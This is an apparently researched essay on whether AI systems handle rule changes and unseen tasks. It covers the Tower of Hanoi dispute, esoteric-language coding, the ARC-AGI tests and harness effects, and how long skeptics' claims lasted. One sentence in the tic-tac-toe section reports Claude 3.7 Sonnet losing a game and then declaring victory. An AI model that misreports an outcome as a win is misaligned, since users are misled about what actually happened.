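The most widely discussed test of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that grew in size while their rules stayed the same. The test addresses the same suspicion as tests that change the rules, that a model knows familiar cases of a task but not the method.

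- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. There are three pegs.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
- Blocks World is another version of the stacking problem.

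Shojaee and colleagues found that the models did well on small versions of each puzzle, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, several models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Gary Marcus asked in a headline whether this was a knockout blow for language models.

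The main objection was that the larger puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write. To move *n* disks, you move the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then the largest, then put the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Fifteen disks take 32,767, and the models had to write out every one. Their limit was about 64,000 tokens, or fewer than two per move. Each move had to name a disk and two pegs, so no model could have fitted the answer in.

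The objection holds for 15 disks but not for eight, which take 255 moves and so leave about 250 tokens for each. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped all cases above 12 disks and pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, so length was not the main problem there either.

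A better explanation may be that puzzles with more disks take more moves, which gives more chances for a mistake. A solver that gets each move right 99 percent of the time finishes five disks, or 31 moves, in about 73 percent of attempts (0.99³¹) and eight disks, or 255 moves, in about 8 percent (0.99²⁵⁵). A small, steady error rate would therefore look like a collapse. But this explanation is incomplete. A steady error rate should not depend on the number of disks, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Removing the randomness from one model's choice of words also did not improve its results.

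River Crossing had a different fault. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, but the puzzle then has no solution with six or more pairs. The first version of the paper counted the models' answers in these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed this out and reran the test with only solvable cases, and the models then handled more than 100 pairs. That is less impressive than it sounds, because with room for four people, repeating a short routine takes any number of pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases and replied that the models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* still found that the models had trouble at around eight disks.

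Other replies changed the form of the answer. Alex Lawsen, in a comment that listed a Claude model as co-author, asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks and reported that they wrote it correctly. Lawsen later explained that the comment had begun as a joke and contained errors. Shojaee and colleagues answered in their revised paper that letting models use tools would defeat the purpose of the test. They compared it to a student wanting to use software in an exam on doing integrals by hand, where the teacher wants to see whether the student understands the method. The comparison is fair if the model has memorized the program, which is likely for a puzzle this famous, but less fair if understanding a method means being able to state it exactly, as a correct program does.

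In November 2025, five months after Apple's paper, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They gave each move to fresh copies of a small language model, along with the rule to follow, and had the copies vote on it. The result is weak evidence about what the model understands, because the plan came from the harness. But it does refute the idea that language models can't carry out a long procedure exactly.

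### A rotation that changes nothing

In August 2025 Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics, told the newly released GPT-5 that he had invented "rotated tic-tac-toe", in which the board turns 90 degrees to the right before the game starts. This is ordinary tic-tac-toe, because an empty board looks the same after a quarter turn. GPT-5 immediately responded that the winning lines stay the same, but it added that people would find the rotated board harder, and ranked a turn to the right as more confusing than a turn to the left. Smith's edited transcript appears in Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out "Rotated" Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…* (2025).

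GPT-5 got the mathematics right but missed that a player would see no difference. Smith contributed to the error by asking whether the rotation made the game harder for people and then which rotation was worst, but a sensible person would have objected to the questions.

When the statistician Andrew Gelman passed the story on in *chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe* (2025), readers reran the test. One suspected that Smith had used the weaker model that ChatGPT gives people by default. In this reader's test, the version that reasons longer answered that a quarter turn of an empty board "looks exactly the same", but in another reader's conversation it got the practical side wrong until the reader corrected it. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that the result was the ordinary game. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a joking reply that generations of masters would have to unlearn everything they knew.

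These are single conversations, and they mostly count against Smith's claim as a statement about language models in general. A less-noticed but more damaging comment in the same thread reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost at *ordinary* tic-tac-toe and then declared victory. If a model hasn't mastered the base task, its failure on a variant is weak evidence about whether its skill carries over. *TTT-Bench*, by Mishra, Liu and colleagues, tested reasoning models on four new games in the style of tic-tac-toe that people find easy. The models did much worse on them than on a standard set of competition mathematics problems.

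### Programming in Brainfuck

Programming is what language models do best, so it is a natural place to change the rules. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, in five *esoteric languages*, which people invented mainly for amusement. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of cells and add or subtract one at a time. To add the number in one cell to the next, a programmer writes a loop that subtracts one from the first cell, moves right, adds one, moves back, and repeats until the first cell is zero. Befunge-98 programs run in two dimensions across a grid, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything out of a few basic functions.

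All five can in principle express any program that Python can, but they appear much less often in the code available to train models. In May 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub had about 685,000 projects with a Python label, 2,028 with a Brainfuck label and 11 with a Shakespeare label. Sharma and Chopra add that companies have little reason to train models on such rarely used languages, so the test should resist contamination.

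The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2 percent, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 when it could see the results of its attempts and retry up to five times. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, and nearly all the problems solved in the other esoteric languages were from the easiest of four levels. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 points, whereas sixteen examples had closed most of the gap for GPT-4 in base 9.

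In the main test the models had a description of the language and, at most, reports on their earlier attempts. EsoLang-Bench's project page also gives results for *coding agents*, models that can run programs and edit files as they work. The best early result was 13.8 percent, in Brainfuck. By June 2026 agents were scoring much higher. The table, from the project page of *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, gives the percentage of the 80 problems that each of six agents solved in four of the languages.

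| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 |

The same model, GPT-5.4, had solved none of the Whitespace problems and 2.5 percent of the Brainfuck problems from a description alone, so the improvement came from the harness. Given tools, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the obscure code instead of writing it by hand. They built up a stock of reusable pieces and tested the results before submitting them. This explains why Whitespace went from the hardest language to the easiest, since a Python program can print invisible characters as easily as visible ones.

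A skeptic can object that the agents avoided the unfamiliar language by working in a familiar one, Python. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested how much this mattered by forbidding agents to generate code with other programs, which lowered their scores in Brainfuck and Befunge-98. So the skeptic is right that much of the skill was in Python. But human programmers also handle awkward languages by writing a translator once and then working in a language they like, and the agents had to work out how the unfamiliar language behaved before they could write a translator for it.

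The method is also hard to transfer to weaker models. Written advice from a strong agent did little to help the others. Working helper code raised the scores of mid-level agents but was not enough for the weakest. Sharma and Chopra's original finding still held in June 2026 for a model like Kimi K2.5 in every language except Whitespace.

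## Can AI systems handle puzzles and games they have never seen?

The Brainfuck test used ordinary programming exercises in unusual languages. A skeptic who suspects that a machine can do only what it has practiced can go further and give every item on a test its own new, hidden rule, as François Chollet's grid puzzles do. Chollet and his colleagues published three versions of the test between 2019 and 2026. AI systems caught up with each one, and a fourth version is in preparation.

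### How to buy a skill

Researchers usually judge a machine by how well it does a particular task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that engineers can reach any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data, as DeepMind did when AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, or by building in knowledge by hand, as IBM did with Deep Blue. Skill at the task is therefore weak evidence of how the program would handle one that nobody prepared it for.

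Chollet used the same argument to defend people accused of the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and we are right to take strong play as a sign of intelligence. A machine may have acquired its skill in another way, in which case we can't draw that conclusion. On this view, the intelligence behind a chess program is that of the researchers who created it. Chollet concluded that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

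He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To measure it, we need to know the range of tasks, how much the system knew beforehand (its *priors*), how much practice it had (its *experience*), and how far the tasks differ from anything in that practice. If two programs learn a new card game equally well, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, unless its engineers had written the strategy into it or trained it on a nearly identical game.

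Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this kind of learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that Chollet considered close to innate in people, such as the idea that touching cells of the same color form an object. Here is a small puzzle in the same style, in which G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is an empty cell.

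```
Example 1                  Example 2                  Test

input       output         input       output         input       output
. . . . .   . . . . .      G G G G .   G G G G .      . G G G G
. G G G .   . G G G .      G . . G .   G Y Y G .      . G . . G
. G . G .   . G Y G .      G G G G .   G G G G .      G G . G G       ?
. G G G .   . G G G .      . . G . .   . . G . .      G . . G .
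. . . . .   . . . . .      . . G G .   . . G G .      G G G G .
```

Empty cells turn yellow when green surrounds them completely. The pocket at the lower right of Example 2 stays empty because it is open on one side. In the test grid, green surrounds five cells, so the answer has five yellow cells. The solver must get all 25 cells right to score. Most people see the rule within seconds. Memorizing this solution doesn't help a program with the next puzzle, which may be about symmetry or counting.

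### Five years, then nine months

The original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, went unbeaten for five years. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. Language models did worse. GPT-3 solved none, and four years later GPT-4o solved about 5 percent. In April 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests and an annual competition. In July ARC Prize announced that an entry had passed 40 percent.

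On December 20, 2024, the foundation reported that OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, had scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. A study at New York University had found that people averaged about 64 percent on a similar set. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the practice puzzles Chollet published, so the hidden puzzles were new to it but of a familiar type.

ARC-AGI-2 followed on March 24, 2025, with the same format and harder puzzles. People scored 60 percent on average, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams, and the best entry scored 24 percent at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize still called the test "undefeated".

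Later the same month, the startup Poetiq reached 75 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at just under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq used the public puzzles, which anyone can study, so its score is not strictly comparable with the competition's. Competition entries must also run offline on limited hardware, which contributes to the 51-point gap between Poetiq and the competition's winner.

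ARC Prize (2025) singled out *refinement loops*, in which a program proposes a solution, checks it and revises it, as that year's advance. Grid puzzles suit this method because the program can check its solution against the examples. For the green puzzle, a model could write a short program that colors every empty cell with no open path to the edge, run it on both example inputs, and rewrite it if the results differ from the outputs shown.

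A year later, competition entries had caught up too. The foundation released the 2026 results on December 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with Yi-Chia Chen scoring highest at 91.25 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

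In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Simon Frieder (2026), another entrant, describes his system. Several copies of an open language model with 176 billion weights each write and test their own solution program, and a further agent inspects the results and revises the answer. The entry scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard, with four graphics cards, twelve hours and no internet connection. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than to any single idea.

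Engineers can also, to some extent, produce skill at ARC through training on similar puzzles. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, according to Faisal. It can't have much general knowledge, yet it did far better than o3, presumably because its training concentrated on puzzles of this type. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, learns only from the puzzle it is solving, and it solves 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, that 4 percent may be more impressive than the other network's 35.69 percent.

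### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched on March 25, 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based video games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and a set of legal actions, but no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal. The player has to try an action, see what changes, guess what the game is about, and drop the guess when a later move contradicts it.

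The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people need when they meet the game for the first time. To get 100 percent, a system must finish every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. A system can therefore score badly by getting stuck early or by finishing levels only after long trial and error.

At launch, the best score was 0.51 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two leading models of the spring, to find out why both scored below 1 percent. On July 9, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent. The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that score "scandalous" for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2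 percent.

On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, depending on the software around it. The table uses the higher score.

| Test | Launch | People | Early AI score | First AI score near or above the human level | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 64% on average | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) | 5 years |
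| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60% on average | 3% (o3, April 2025) | 75% on public puzzles (Poetiq, December 2025) | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% by definition | 0.5% (March 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5 months |

Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. For example, it recorded which way a part of the machinery was pointing and which button changed its direction.

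### What a model keeps between moves

Astra's two scores come from two *harnesses*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's actions. A language model has no memory of its own between requests, so the harness determines what information it has when it chooses its next action.

With the foundation's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's maker. It stores the model's reasoning in encrypted form and returns it to the model at the next move. When the conversation gets too long, the harness condenses the older part into a summary, which is called *compaction*.

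OpenAI had started the argument over harnesses in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retained reasoning and compaction had roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that it used one standardized setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. Starting with Astra, it published both scores.

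| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the adapter, so even the ranking of companies depends on which setup is used.

The Standard score is the right one for comparing models under identical conditions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the models used different harnesses. The comparable scores are 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol, still an eightfold rise in two months.

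The adapter score is more relevant to whether AI can handle an unfamiliar game. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so a test that discards a machine's reasoning after each action handicaps it. The adapter also contains no information about the games. It retains reasoning and summarizes long conversations, which is useful in any lengthy task.

With the Standard harness, Astra was probably spending much of its effort working out again what it had worked out a move earlier. Its score with that harness fell from 62.7 to 38.6 percent when ARC Prize reduced its reasoning effort from maximum to medium. With the adapter, its score stayed above 98 percent at both settings, and Constantin reports 96.7 percent with no extra reasoning. In the cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter.

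Some harnesses provide more than memory. Schema, which Zeng and colleagues built, has a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against the record of earlier moves, and use it to plan its next moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness and 95.4 percent with Schema. The comparison slightly favors Schema, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Schema's designers also supplied its method for approaching unknown games, which is a prior in Chollet's terms, so they deserve part of the credit. Astra arrived at a similar method without being told to.

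Neither harness can show how much Astra had practiced before the test. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's actions during the game, which is only part of the experience Chollet cared about. The foundation published 25 games at launch, and companies could have spent the next five months training models on similar games. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did. The hidden games were also not perfectly secret. ARC Prize bars model providers from keeping the test data, but it calls this set "semi-private" because the games pass through the companies' servers and could leak a little over time.

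Even if OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, Astra still had to discover the rules of each hidden game, and a general ability to do that is close to what Chollet wanted to measure. The remaining doubt is how far this ability extends beyond small games on a colored grid.

### What skeptics answered

The foundation did not call Astra AGI. In its post, it praised a "step-function change" in capability but noted that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed, predictable mechanics and definite goals. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

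The foundation also playfully compared the energy use of a person and Astra. A person's brain uses electricity worth less than a tenth of a cent per game, whereas Astra's best run cost $18,817 at OpenAI's prices. The ratio means little because it compares an energy cost with a commercial price, but people are obviously far cheaper to run.

Gary Marcus replied on the day the scores came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model "pretty impressive" and a probable advance, and did not dispute the ARC scores. He rejected the suggestion by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that they proved AGI. He wrote that the key question was how robustly Astra can model new environments, and he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

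That is a reasonable expectation, but it is harder to check than his 2018 remarks about AlphaZero, which specified a system and a board size. Almost any complex product has problems with open-ended tasks, so a more useful prediction would specify a task, a level of performance and a date.

Marcus also felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Astra writes such models down. This is partly fair, since Astra's rules and shorthand are symbolic and seem to be part of how it solves the games. But Marcus and his opponents disagreed largely about whether engineers would have to build symbolic machinery into their systems or whether a network could learn to use symbols. Marcus notes that little is public about how Astra works, so its success can't yet settle that disagreement.

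### Full-size video games

Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, and his colleagues had published a broader challenge earlier in the controversy over game-playing machines. In their 2026 paper, summarized in NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, they argue that AI still struggles to play a game it has never seen.

Togelius and colleagues describe the limits of each main method. Reinforcement learning produces specialists that may fail when colors or positions on the screen shift, as in the Breakout tests. Planning programs handle more games, but they need a fast and accurate simulation of each one, which most modern video games don't offer. Language models do surprisingly poorly, and their successes at famous games tend to depend on software that people wrote for that game. Togelius and colleagues suspect that language models perform poorly because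 they are trained on text instead of sequences of play, and that a solution would probably require new architectures.

Astra's result counts against part of this, because Astra is a language model and it did well at games that were new to it, using software that contained nothing specific to any of them. Togelius and colleagues also thought that language models lack a way to accumulate knowledge over a long interaction. The jump from 62.7 to 99.9 percent suggests that much of this limitation came from the harness, and that retaining the model's own reasoning largely fixes it, at least over the length of a small game.

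However, Togelius and colleagues set a higher bar than ARC-AGI-3. They want an AI that can learn a game it has never seen in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without massive simulation. The foundation's human testers spent about ten minutes on each ARC-AGI-3 game, judging by the figures in its energy estimate. A commercial video game may have a three-dimensional world, fast action, other characters with their own goals, and a story in which an early choice matters twenty hours later.

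OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, which takes tens of hours. But that game came out in 2004 and guides to it are all over the internet, so it doesn't test whether a model can play an unseen game. A good test would use a large unreleased game with no guides, and give people and machines the same number of hours. Nobody seems to have published such a test with a model of Astra's generation. The claim that AI can't play a new game is therefore false for small games, but it hasn't been tested on large ones.

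### Rules announced at the start

Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes the "Gardner test", named after Martin Gardner, who wrote the magazine's column on mathematical games. An AI taking the test would receive the rules of a strategy game in plain English only when play begins, and would have to play without human help. One of Gardner's examples was reverse tic-tac-toe, in which the first player to get three in a row loses.

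The idea for the Gardner test comes from *general game playing*, a field that the Stanford computer scientist Michael Genesereth did much to shape. In its competitions, programs on ordinary laptops receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language at the start, then play against one another. The Gardner test gives the rules in English instead, and a single illegal move means failure. The article's objection is that language models treat a prompt more as a suggestion than as a strict rule.

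This test differs from ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules. Discovering rules is usually harder than reading them. But ARC-AGI-3 has no opponent, and because the game supplies the legal actions, a player who misunderstands the rules loses efficiency but isn't disqualified. Astra's score is therefore weak evidence of how strictly it can follow rules against an opponent who looks for mistakes.

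Other evidence suggests that current systems would do fairly well. An AI agent that can write code could turn the English rules into a program, then use it to list the legal moves and search ahead, much as the strongest agents wrote translators for Brainfuck. That would meet the demand for precision, though a skeptic might again object that the result came from the tool rather than the AI. Playing well in any game whatsoever would be harder, since a legal move can still be a bad one. The article sets no standard for how well the machine must play, so two people could watch the same match and disagree about whether it had passed.

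### Did the ARC tests move the goalposts?

Each time AI did well, the foundation released a harder test, which understandably annoys people who build AI systems. But the record of what Chollet and his colleagues announced in advance mostly supports them.

When o3 succeeded in December 2024, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said that passing the test was not the same as achieving AGI. He predicted that o3 might score below 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computing, while a smart person could score above 95. This variant claim was unusually precise, and o3's score of 3 percent in April 2025 supported it, although the foundation's tests at the highest reasoning setting mostly failed to finish. His estimate for people was optimistic, since the average person scored 60 percent.

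The foundation published early results from a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025, while competition entries were still far below human level on ARC-AGI-2. It therefore can't have invented the interactive games as an excuse after AI systems solved the grid puzzles. When it launched the full version, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra. It also plans to release a new version roughly every year whatever the scores, partly because hidden puzzles leak over time.

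At each launch, the ARC Prize Foundation claimed only that current AI systems failed and people did not, which was true in March 2025 and March 2026. It did not forecast how long this would last. Readers who took a score below 1 percent to mean that AI was far from handling new situations drew a conclusion about time that the score could not support, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than half a year.

The accusation of moving the goalposts has more force against the benchmark's name and early promises. Chollet presented the original ARC in 2019 as a measure of "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about new problems without relying on what one has learned. If it had measured that, a system that outscored the average person should have been about as good at such reasoning as the average person. But Chollet said that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. ARC-AGI-1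 probably measured something narrower than he first thought. Adding "AGI" to the name later also encouraged people to read more into a high score than the organizers would accept.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. They may not fit the foundation's rule that its tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI, because most people find it hard to come up with new ideas. If only gifted people can do them, the foundation will have raised the standard a machine has to meet from the average person to an expert.

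## How often did the claims hold?

ARC-AGI-3 remained unbeaten for five months, and Go for almost nineteen years after Deep Blue's victory. Cases vary so much that a single well-chosen one can support nearly any view of variant claims, so it is better to count many cases by the same rules.

### What counts as a case

A case counts if somebody named the variant, the claim or the test has a date, and there is a bar for deciding whether the variant has fallen. If the claimant set a bar, that bar applies, however strict it is. Christian Freeling's three lost games at Havannah therefore count as a fall, although he won the match. If the claimant set no bar, the human baseline applies or, where nobody has measured people, the same system's score on the base task. A score within five percentage points of the bar is enough, because human scores easily vary by that much depending on who takes the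 test.

These rules leave out some well-known claims. Brooks did not name the rule change that would defeat AlphaGo, and Marcus did not say how many horses riding astronauts a program had to draw correctly. Nobody seems to have published a systematic retest of the leading models on base-9 sums or altered river crossings. Researchers still disagree about which remarks in Apple's arithmetic questions were irrelevant. Nim is left out because the claim about it concerned only learning by self-play, and a program that uses Bouton's formula could already play it.

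In the last column of the table, *new method* means that the first system to succeed relied on an idea the failing systems lacked. *New system* means that someone built or trained another system using known methods. *Tools* means that an existing language model succeeded once it could run code or had better software around it. A plus sign marks a variant that systems still failed in the latest published test.

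| Variant | Claim or launch | Fell | Years | What did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, after chess | 1997 | 2016 | 18.7 | New method |
| Havannah | 2002 | 2012 | 10 | New method |
| Arimaa | 2003 | 2015 | 12 | New system |
| Photographs with tiny pixel changes | 2013 | Standing (2024) | 11+ | |
| Atari games with altered layouts, no retraining | 2017 | Standing (2025) | 8+ | |
| Go on other board sizes | 2018 | 2019 | 1.1 | New system |
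| HellaSwag | 2019 | 2023 | 3.8 | New system |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 2022 | 3 | New system |
| ObjectNet | 2019 | 2021 | 1.1 | New system |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 2024 | 5.1 | New method |
| Five unlikely pictures | 2022 | 2025 | 3 | New system |
| Disguised planning problems | 2022 | 2026 | 4 | New method |
| Ring attacks on Go programs | 2022 | Standing (2024) | 1.5+ | |
| Analogies in a scrambled alphabet | 2024 | 2024 | under 1 | Tools |
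| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 2025 | 0.8 | New system |
| Olympiad proofs | 2025 | 2025 | 0.3 | New system |
| Animals with an extra leg | 2025 | Standing (2026) | 1+ | |
| Tower of Hanoi with many disks | 2025 | 2025 | 0.4 | Tools |
| Esoteric programming languages | 2026 | 2026 | under 0.5 | Tools |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | 2026 | 0.4 | New system |

AI systems have succeeded at 16 of the 20 variants. How often the skeptics were right depends on which of the three claims they were making.

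All 20 claims were correct if they meant that the systems of the day failed. In three cases, though, an existing model passed once it had tools.

If they meant that the method could not do it, whether they were right depends on what they thought was missing. Thirteen of the 16 falls took at least a new system, so "not without retraining" was usually right. Only four took a new idea: random playouts and neural networks for Go, Monte Carlo tree search for Havannah, and training language models to reason at length for ARC-AGI-1 and the planning problems. The line between a new idea and a better version of an old one is blurry, and someone else might also count the picture bet, because OpenAI moved the image generator inside the language model.

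The claims held up badly as claims about AI in general. AI succeeded at 14 of the 20 variants within ten years. Three variants lasted longer (Go, Arimaa and the pixel changes), and AI has not yet succeeded at the other three, which are less than ten years old. Only four people gave a time limit: Piet Hut for Go, Omar Syed for Arimaa, Freeling for Havannah and the commenter Vitor for the five pictures. All four were too pessimistic about AI, Hut by more than eighty years, but Freeling and Vitor came close to winning their bets.

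### How long a variant lasts

The 16 variants that have fallen lasted a median of about two years. This is too short an estimate for variants in general because it leaves out the four that have not fallen. Each of those four has lasted at least as long as the time listed in the table.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each patient for as long as anyone was watching and then drops them from the calculation. Applied to the table, it works like this:

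| Time since the claim | Variants still being followed | Falls | Share still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 20 | 6 | 14/20 = 70% |
| 1.1 years | 13 | 2 | 70% × 11/13 = 59% |
| 3 years | 10 | 2 | 59% × 8/10 = 47% |

Fourteen variants survive the first year, but the count drops to 13 at 1.1 years because the test with extra legs has only about a year of results. The ring attack leaves the count after a year and a half, when its results also end. The share still standing drops below half at three years, which is the median. Even if none of the four standing variants ever falls, the median rises only to about 3.4 years.

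The five-point allowance matters more. It counts HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ObjectNet and the planning problems as beaten, although the systems came close to the bar without quite reaching it. If those four near misses don't count, the median is about five years. A variant typically lasts three to five years, but the spread is very wide.

### Which kinds fell, and whether they now fall faster

| Kind of variant | Cases | Fell | Years to fall |
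|---|---|---|---|
| Another board game | 3 | 3 | 10 to 18.7 |
| Changed size, layout, rules or symbols | 6 | 5 | 0.4 to 4 |
| New pictures or questions | 6 | 5 | 0.3 to 3.8 |
| Fresh tasks (ARC) | 3 | 3 | 0.4 to 5.1 |
| Inputs chosen to cause failure, with repeated search | 2 | 0 | |

The only kind of claim that has always held is the kind where an attacker can search for new weaknesses after every repair. HellaSwag and WinoGrande also selected questions that fooled machines, but they did so once, against the models of 2019, so later models faced a fixed set of questions. A new defense for KataGo, by contrast, has to face an attack that its builders have not yet seen. Two cases are few, but the reason for the difference is clear enough that more cases would probably show the same pattern.

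Comparing the times in the table directly would exaggerate how much faster variants now fall, because any claim from 2025 that has already fallen must have fallen quickly. It is fairer to compare how many fell within a year of the claim. None of the 13 variants from 2022 or earlier did, although two missed that mark by only a month or so. Six of the seven from 2024 onward did.

That is a large change, and counting the missing cases would not remove it. If the irrelevant remarks from 2024 counted as a variant that lasted more than a year, the figure would be six of eight. But the mix of tasks has changed too. Most of the recent variants test language models, which companies are spending heavily to improve, and nobody has put comparable money into Arimaa. Three of the recent variants also fell when models were simply given tools, which takes less time than training a new system.

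### Why the table is a biased sample

People remember a claim when it fails spectacularly, like Hut's prediction that it might take computers a hundred years to beat humans at Go, or when it holds against expectations, as with the ring attack. They forget correct predictions about minor programs and suspicions that are immediately proved wrong. When Scale AI's researchers wrote new grade-school math problems, the leading models did as well on them as on the old ones, but hardly anyone cites this as a failed variant claim.

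Many of the people behind these cases also made no forecast. The ARC Prize Foundation and the researchers who tested Olympiad proofs, for example, reported a weakness that existed at the time. The years in the table therefore measure how long a weakness lasted, and they measure how wrong a forecaster was in only four cases.

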